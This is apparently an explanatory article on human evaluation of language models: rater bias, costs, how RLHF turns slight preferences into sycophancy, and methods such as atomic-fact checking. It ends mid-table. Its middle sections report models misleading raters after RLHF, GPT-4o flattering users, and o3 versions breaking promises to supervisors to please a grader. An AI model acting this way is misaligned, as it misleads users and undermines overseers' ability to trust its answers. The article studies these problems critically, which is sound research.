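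Elangovan and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts email replies. How much people like the drafts may have little to do with how much time the drafts save. A trial could randomly switch the drafting tool on or off for each incoming email, then record how long people take to reply and how many replies contain mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues point out that somebody has to build the software first, and that a clumsy interface could hide the benefit of a good model.

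A measurable outcome can also be the wrong one to measure. METR distinguishes speed from value, since a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard much faster than usual when the project hardly needed one. A tool that saves one person time can also create work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, while the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per code change grew several times faster. These records can't prove that AI was the cause, but a trial that timed only the person using the tool would miss such problems.

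### What the trials cost

The totals below give a rough idea of the expense. They are estimates of payments to participants, based on the published rates, and exclude bonuses, software and researchers' time.

| Study | What participants did | Approximate pay in total |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 3,132 people answered six questions each | £940 |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 people assessed up to two medical scenarios each | £2,900 |
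| Mozannar and colleagues | 243 people spent 35 minutes coding | $3,600 |
| METR's survey | 349 people filled in a questionnaire | $49,000 |
| Becker and colleagues (2025) | 16 people did about 490 hours of their normal work | $74,000 |

Measuring performance can be cheap if the task takes minutes and has a known answer. It becomes expensive when the task is real professional work, but so does asking professionals for their opinions. METR's survey cost about two-thirds as much in participants' pay as its first randomised trial, although METR calls surveys cheap and such trials very expensive. Measuring performance also has less visible expenses than participants' pay. Bean and colleagues needed seven doctors to write the scenarios and set the answers, and Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand.

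Trials also need enough people to detect a difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap Δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of individual results. Task times in Mozannar and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 153 seconds, so detecting a one-minute saving would take about 100 people per group. They had about 25 to 35 for each model in each form, which helps to explain why several of their comparisons were inconclusive. Detecting a half-minute saving would take four times as many people.

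In the medical study, neither simulated patients nor exam questions were a good substitute for human participants. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, but their scores across scenarios were unrelated to real people's. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded. A developer who can't afford a human trial for every new model could still run one occasionally to check whether a cheaper measure, such as how much accepted code people keep, tracks the outcome that matters.

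### When satisfaction is the goal

Defenders of ratings can reply that a satisfied user is a good result in itself. The international standard definition of usability, which Elangovan and colleagues quote, includes satisfaction alongside effectiveness and efficiency. If someone turns to a chatbot for a bedtime story or for company, there may be no further outcome to measure, and a model that people enjoy more is better at the job.

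The reply is somewhat persuasive even for work. A developer may reasonably choose a tool that makes the day less tiring, whether or not it saves time. One developer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this figure as weak evidence, partly because it used a language model to estimate the salaries, but people clearly value these tools.

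Satisfaction is a poorer guide when it rests on a false belief about performance. The developers in the first trial thought AI was saving them time, and some might have liked it less if they had known it wasn't. Someone who asks which symptoms need an ambulance wants the correct answer, so a wrong one fails them even if they are pleased with it.

Ratings also depend on when people are asked. Elangovan and colleagues cite research in which a product's appearance strongly influenced people's opinions at first, or in one-off tests, but much less over time, as usability came to matter more. Most chatbot ratings come from one-off tests. If the goal is user satisfaction, asking people after several weeks of use should measure it better than asking them right after the chatbot's first answer.

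## What happens when models are trained on biased judgements

Bias in human ratings misleads people who read the results. If a developer also trains a model on those ratings, the bias can change what the model writes.

RLHF usually takes four steps. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers. They then have it write several answers to each prompt and ask raters to choose between them. Next they train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a number, the reward, which should be higher for answers raters would choose. Finally, the first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

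The last step needs no raters, so developers can run it on far more answers than people could judge. But no one is checking when the reward model gives a bad answer a high score.

### From a rater's mistake to a model's habit

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. R* is whether an answer is actually correct, R^human is the verdict of a rater with limited time, and R^train is the score that the training algorithm uses in place of a rater. Developers want to raise R*, but they optimise R^train. In the earlier example, the plain, correct answer has the higher R*, but the polished, false one has the higher R^human, so a reward model that predicts raters perfectly will also give the polished one a higher score.

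Most reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula as the leaderboards, with each answer's reward, r, in place of a model's strength. As with average scores, collecting enough comparisons keeps noise from changing which answer ranks higher, but a bias that raters share still can.

Training can then turn a slight bias into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the last step, which maximises reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. The chance of the model writing answer y becomes proportional to

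(chance before training) × e^(β·r(y)),

where β measures how hard the training pushes for reward.

Suppose that when a user states a false belief, an untrained model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The gap in reward between the two answers is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β).

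| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The raters were almost evenly split, but the model ends up agreeing nearly every time. The example assumes that all agreeing answers are equally good, which isn't true of real answers. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 10 would raise this to just 7%.

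Optimisation also amplifies accuracy when accurate answers get higher rewards. To see how often they do, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as a wrong answer that the user thinks may be right. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

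They then had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, as a simple substitute for training. As N increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

Shapira and colleagues also show how to cancel the effect in theory, by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would keep agreement at 30%. But the developer would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement with them, even when it is only implied.

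### Raters who approved more and caught less

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for questions about long passages and Deepseek-Coder for programming problems. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version an output came from.

The reading task was the three-minute task described earlier. The ten programming raters, students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

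For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about these passages, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the coding task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two raters. True correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

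| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Raters didn't become lazier either, since they spent as long on the reading task after RLHF as before, and slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

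Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. In one, the model defended choice A at first and choice B by the end. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing.

After RLHF, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the raters wrote. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but that model's wrong programs often failed the first test a rater tried.

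Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make a model misleading.

### Was the experiment a fair test of RLHF?

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two tasks, two kinds of rater and yes-or-no verdicts. Raters with more time might have caught more errors. The models were also small and are now old. A larger problem came to light when Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

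Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models in the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could score how an argument sounded but not check whether it was right. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, because the software cut the text off after a few hundred tokens. When the researchers had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, it rated 86% to 88% of the cut versions as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

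A model in that position can do little better than guess, and the model in the repeat of the original training seems to have done so. It chose A almost every time in some runs and B almost every time in others. With two options, guessing gives about 50% accuracy, which is roughly where the original model started and finished. Its lack of improvement in correctness is therefore much less surprising than it first appears.

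Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With the reward model based on Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The model therefore needed the full passage to learn to answer, though the change of model or the reasoning step also seems to have mattered.

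*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

The second point has some merit, because real raters often can't check an answer, and a reward model trained on their verdicts may learn mainly what sounds right. But the raters in this experiment could at least search the passage, so the reward model was less able to check answers than the people it stood in for. The original paper also presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

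People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique doesn't undo that result because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. But the experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it. The programming result is less damaged. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a strict limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect there. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products.

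### Agreeing with the user

The best-documented bias of this kind is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five chatbots they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

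To see whether raters encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. An increase of that size would raise an even chance to about 56%, close to the 55% in the worked example.

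They also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. Answers that agreed with the misconception scored higher than bare corrections 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing answers, since the corrections gave no explanation and each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

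Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but some was present before it began, so earlier training probably contributed. Using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two forms of sycophancy.

A newer analysis from Meta suggests that raters are less keen on flattery than they had seemed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is helpful when the user is right. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Often, the preferred answer agreed with the user no more than the rejected one did.

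| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, which came from raters in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But on invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Arena voters picked the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Anthropic's crowdworkers picked it 3.4 points more often, and Community Alignment raters picked it 2.3 points less often.

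Raters differ in how much they favor flattery, and this seems to depend heavily on the task and the raters. Arena voters judge replies to their own prompts, which may partly explain the difference. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such votes makes models more sycophantic, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. None of these studies tested that directly, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the data either. The worked example shows why even a modest preference could be harmful once training starts.

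### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

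The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory and the freshness of the data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

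OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with and without the new reward, so it is uncertain how much the reward contributed to the problem. The account is still informative because user approval was part of both the training and the final check, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in that kind of trial.

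Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because user tests had gone well. Its other pre-release tests also generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

### Do people rate flattery highly?

Later experiments mostly confirm that people like a model that takes their side, at least when they ask for personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not. People rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also surer that they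 had been in the right, rating this 25% higher than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

A chatbot can't know who was right in a conflict after hearing only one side, so this doesn't measure missed errors. A second experiment used written scenarios in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects on people's judgement were larger, with ratings of being in the right 62% higher after a sycophantic answer. The gain in rated quality was again 9%.

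In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. At least some of them therefore seem to have known that they were choosing it for something other than its advice.

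A third study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), suggests that people may dislike bluntness more than they like flattery. It compared an objective assistant, a baseline one and two with different degrees of sycophancy in everyday tasks. The objective assistant got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. The baseline assistant had the highest average satisfaction (4.41, against 3.76 for the objective one), though it did not differ significantly from the sycophantic ones. If this holds up, a developer may not need flattery to earn good ratings. However, ordinary assistants may already be fairly sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

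### Training with fewer human verdicts

Developers now train language models on automatic checks and grades from other language models as well as on human preferences. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with the company's written principles and whether users like an answer, but it doesn't give their weights. Claude 2, released in 2023, was already trained on both human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

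Developers publish too little to show clearly how much each source contributes to a leading model in 2026. Preferences probably still matter most for tone, advice and open-ended writing.

Automatic checks remove the effect of a rater's taste for polish or agreement, but they reward only what they test. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, no person judged the programs during training. The reward depended on two simple tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests. A more complete set of tests would have made this harder, but it takes more work to write.

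Developers who replace raters with written principles to avoid a bias can end up reintroducing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a version of Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then used a language model with these criteria to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and compared the result with training on criteria favouring the opposite value.

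After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the 20 chosen values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. The gap was only 0.3 points at step 10, so training widened it. Models trained with a neutral grader agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of cases, so emphasising the values added just two points. The researchers picked the values because they seemed likely to cause this problem, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that model graders can pass on a bias, but not how often they do in practice.

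People can at least read and correct criteria like these. A bias in a reward model trained on thousands of votes is harder to find, because no rater wrote it down.

A different problem arises if a model learns to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

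| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader much more closely, even against its developers' stated wishes. In coding tasks, models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tasks. These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that people used. Højmark and colleagues also think the tendency depends on the situation and may be weaker in ordinary chat than in tasks that resemble training.

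The graders in the invented documents were automatic, and the study didn't test how such a model would behave with human raters. A model that has only picked up a habit of writing long or agreeable answers will exploit the biases that its training rewarded, but one that pursues whatever its grader approves of could also exploit new ones. If the grader can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, Højmark and colleagues expect this second kind of model to aim for what looks correct.

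## Ways of setting the task that reduce errors

A rater can give an answer 5 out of 5 for accuracy without checking any of it. Most proposals try to make this harder by asking narrower questions, choosing raters who know the subject, or giving raters tools for checking. Shuffling the order of answers and repeating some ratings also help, but they don't require raters to check claims.

### Checking one claim at a time

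To assess accuracy, Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a text into atomic facts, short statements that each make a single claim, and checking each one separately. Suppose a model summarises a drug trial: "The trial enrolled 400 adults. It lasted twelve weeks. The drug lowered blood pressure more than a placebo did. Nobody who took it had a serious side effect." One rater gives the summary 5 out of 5 for accuracy because it reads well, while a second rater compares each claim with the trial's report.

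| Claim | What the report says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 400 adults | 400 adults | True |
| It lasted twelve weeks | Twelve weeks | True |
| The drug beat a placebo | A larger fall in blood pressure with the drug | True |
| Nobody who took it had a serious side effect | Nine people did | False |

The summary now scores 3 out of 4, and anyone reading the results can see which claim was wrong.

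Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied this method to biographies of 183 people written by three chatbots of the time. Freelancers split each biography into facts, starting from a language model's draft list. Other freelancers then looked up each fact in Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 facts, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

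When two freelancers labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the chatbot. Min and colleagues also re-examined 30 facts from one chatbot that the freelancers had marked as unsupported, and found that three labels were wrong. They didn't report a similar check of the facts marked as supported, where any missed errors would be.

Each biography cost $4 to evaluate. At the freelancers' rates of $15 to $25 an hour, that pays for 10 to 16 minutes, or less than half a minute per fact. Freelancers can work this fast when most of the evidence is on one Wikipedia page, but a claim in a legal memo could take an hour to check.

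Checking small units also makes raters' scores less noisy. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had three people judge how faithful each of 120 summaries was to its source, either as a whole or clause by clause. Judging clause by clause reduced the typical spread between raters from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 for summaries of short stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical papers.

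Part of this fall is arithmetic. If a rater misjudges each of 20 clauses with probability 0.1, independently, the noise in the total score is only

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 points out of 100. The story comparison also used different raters for the two methods. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so judging clauses made the estimates more precise without changing the conclusion. Krishna and colleagues found that raters could save work by judging a random half of the clauses. This put about 94% of pairs of summaries in the same order as judging every clause, if we ignore ties.

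Neither study tested whether splitting protects raters from being swayed by good prose. Splitting should help, because a bare claim has no confident tone, headings or surrounding argument. But psychologists have found the illusory truth effect with single-sentence statements, so a rater can still accept an isolated claim because it sounds familiar. Most of the protection probably comes from having to look the claim up.

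### What a list of claims leaves out

If the model deletes the false sentence about side effects, the three remaining claims are all true and the score rises to 100%, but a patient reading the summary still won't learn about the nine people who were harmed. If the model keeps that sentence and adds four trivial true ones, the score rises from 75% to 88%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision, the share of stated facts that are supported, and not how much of the important information a text contains. The score also weights every fact equally, so a wrong trial length lowers it as much as a false statement about safety.

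One remedy is to check for missing facts as well. Researchers list the facts that a good answer should contain, and raters check which of them appear. If the list for the drug trial has five facts and the shortened summary contains three, the summary scores 60% for completeness. However, researchers rather than raters then judge which facts are important enough to include on the list.

Splitting a sentence can also remove a condition that makes a claim true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The shortened claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" no longer specifies the year or the territory. But if the sentence is kept whole, one wrong year makes the entire claim false.

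Their solution is to store the main claim with its conditions attached and score each part. The French example has three parts, so it would score two out of three if only the year were wrong. Liu and colleagues tested an automated version on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' freelancers had checked. The idea is sensible, but it brought scores only slightly closer to the human ones. With their main model, the average difference was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for a method that keeps conditions inside the claim and 8.5 for one that splits everything.

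A text can mislead even when every claim in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had a language model retell summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing with John first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

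An automated version of FActScore couldn't tell the altered summaries from the accurate ones. It scored 50.5 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The same language model scored 64.2 when it judged each text as a whole, which is still poor. Annotators who checked a sample of the altered summaries found that the meaning differed from the original in at least 96% of cases at every level of difficulty. Their task was easier than most raters' because they compared each altered summary with the accurate one. Still, a rater who has checked every claim should also read the whole text and record whether it gives a false impression. Coherence also needs a separate judgement, because it is a property of the whole text.

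### Marking errors where they occur

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method for evaluating machine translation, keeps the text whole. A trained translator reads the translation beside the original, highlights each error, and records its type and severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gave most major errors 5 penalty points, most minor errors 1, and minor punctuation errors 0.1.

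They used MQM to re-evaluate translations from a 2020 competition, including some written by people. They also asked crowdworkers and a separate group of professional translators to score the same texts on a plain scale from 0 to 6. The table gives the ranks of five of the ten English-to-German entries.

| Translation | Competition's own ratings | Crowdworkers, plain scale | Professionals, plain scale | Professionals marking errors |
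|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

For Chinese-to-English translation, the competition's ranking was negatively correlated with the ranking from error marking. One human translation ranked last of nine in the competition but second of ten when professionals marked errors.

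The biggest disagreement in the table is over the human paraphrase, in which linguists avoided the usual wording as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations because these are easy to rate, while professionals can see that a freer one is correct.

Much of the improvement seems to come from using professional raters rather than from marking errors. Professionals using the plain scale produced nearly the same ranking as professionals marking errors. They also separated the German entries much more clearly than crowdworkers did on the same scale. The professionals' average scores ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowdworkers' ranged from 4.85 to 5.31. The professionals rated each passage three times and the crowdworkers only once, but extra ratings reduce noise and wouldn't by themselves widen the range of averages. Freitag and colleagues argue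 that marking errors becomes worthwhile when systems are close in quality, as the best ones now often are.

MQM is expensive because it needs trained specialists. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler method that leaves out the error types. The rater highlights each problem, marks it as minor or major, and then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100 with the highlights still visible. The raters were translators and bilingual speakers, and didn't need MQM training.

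When raters marked the errors in a translation before scoring it, their scores put 94.9% of 78 pairs of translation systems in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM evaluation. A new group of MQM specialists agreed with that evaluation equally often, while scores given without marking errors agreed clearly less often. The first group's final scores also matched the MQM ranking better than a formula that added up their marks. Marking therefore seems to help mainly by making raters find the problems before they choose a score.

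The number of marks is much less reliable than the ranking. On the same translations, one group using the simpler method marked 0.45 errors per passage and another marked 1.00. The two groups of MQM specialists differed even more, marking 0.53 and 3.37. A figure such as half an error per passage therefore means little unless the same people have also marked a competing system's translations.

Adding up penalties also puts long texts at a disadvantage, as Kocmi and colleagues point out. Suppose a chatbot's long answer makes 20 claims, two of them false, and a short one makes four, one of them false. If each false claim counts as a major error worth 5 penalty points, the long answer gets 10 points and the short one gets 5, so the short one wins. The long answer wins if the score is the share of claims that are true, 90% to 75%. Researchers should choose between these rules before they see the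 results.

Errors are also unusually easy to mark in translation, because the rater has the original on the screen. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can highlight a clumsy phrase just as easily, but can't tell that a date is wrong without looking it up. Marking factual errors therefore requires the same access to evidence as checking atomic facts.

### Choosing, testing and paying raters

Expertise helped greatly in translation, but a qualification doesn't prove that someone will catch errors in a particular task. Elangovan and colleagues suggest having each rater first judge an exam set of items with known answers. Suppose the exam contains ten wrong answers, and raters must catch at least eight. A rater who misses 10% of errors will pass 93% of the time, while one who misses 40%, about the rate for Wen and colleagues' raters before the model was trained with RLHF, will pass only 17% of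 the time. The exam also needs correct answers, so that raters can't pass by rejecting everything, and some of the wrong answers should be well written.

Attention checks are easier to add but catch a different problem. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) twice told participants to choose a particular option. Of the 507 people they recruited, they removed only three for failing these checks, compared with 25 for finishing in under eight minutes. Such checks can identify someone who clicks without reading, but not someone who reads every word and believes a false claim.

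Raters also need enough time for the job, and paying them for accuracy can't replace it. Wen and colleagues offered raters a bonus for correct verdicts but gave them no time to read the passages. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, payment didn't make up for bad AI advice either.

A bonus can be too small to make careful work worthwhile. Suppose a rater earns $1 per answer, plus 50 cents if the verdict is correct. A careful rater who judges six answers an hour and gets 90% right earns $8.70 an hour. A rater who skims 30 answers an hour and gets 60% right earns $39. Paying by the hour for a fixed batch removes the reward for rushing. Bonuses also require the researcher to know some of the correct answers in advance.

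Another option is to have one group judge style and another judge facts. This stops a rater's style score from influencing their accuracy score, but the fact-checkers can still form an overall impression that affects their verdicts, as Hosking and colleagues' error-checkers seem to have done. Giving the fact-checkers a list of plainly worded claims and the sources, without the original answer, would probably work better. None of these studies compared that arrangement with having one person do both jobs.

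### Warnings and the decision to check

An evaluator could easily show raters a notice that the model can make mistakes, as many chatbots do, but general notices have often been ineffective, including the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

Nahar and colleagues had slightly better results. They gave 419 people 18 questions with answers by GPT-3.5. Six answers were correct, six contained a subtle invention and six contained an obvious one. For a question about the sun's colour when seen from space, the correct answer was white, the subtle invention was pale violet and the obvious one was neon green. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

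| Answer | Average accuracy rating without a warning (1 to 5) | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious invention | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but not of correct ones, so it didn't just make people more suspicious of everything. The effect was small, and even with a warning, people rated the subtle inventions slightly above the middle of the scale. Two-thirds of the answers were false, a much higher share than users of current chatbots normally see. In ordinary use, a warning would usually be unnecessary, and people may start to ignore it.

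Some people don't check answers even when they are given a way to do so. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer that was right half the time. A button opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never did. Whether someone checked depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the question. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to check other sources.

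People who visited more websites were no more accurate. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was which non-primates were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 study of elephants is better known. Someone who doubted the chatbot's answer of "Asian elephants" could easily find a page that seemed to confirm it. Yazan and colleagues think people often stopped at the first source that agreed with the chatbot.

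People who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right, and the researchers suggest using such tools to check answers. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual. People who were better at the task may have been more likely to use them.

The warm version of the chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because it was statistically significant, while the effect on agreement with correct answers was not. But the two estimates are almost the same size, so warmth may make people more likely to agree in general, not specifically worse at noticing errors. Either way, raters don't need to see the emojis or the opening praise to check facts.

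The simplest way to get raters to check claims is to make checking part of the task. A form can require them to paste in the passage that supports or contradicts each claim before they can complete their verdict. This takes longer, and a rater who wants to avoid checking can still paste something irrelevant, but a researcher can inspect a sample of the passages.

### Help from another model

A language model can read a long source in seconds and use it to help the rater. The simplest form of help is a suggested verdict that the rater accepts or corrects, but *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post on LLM judges, warns that this invites anchoring. It cites a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong.

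Whether an LLM judge's verdict helps a rater depends on which errors the judge catches. Suppose half of a set of wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished, and the rater follows the verdict 80% of the time. The catch rates below are invented.

| Wrong answers | Caught by the rater alone | Caught by the judge | Caught by the rater with the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
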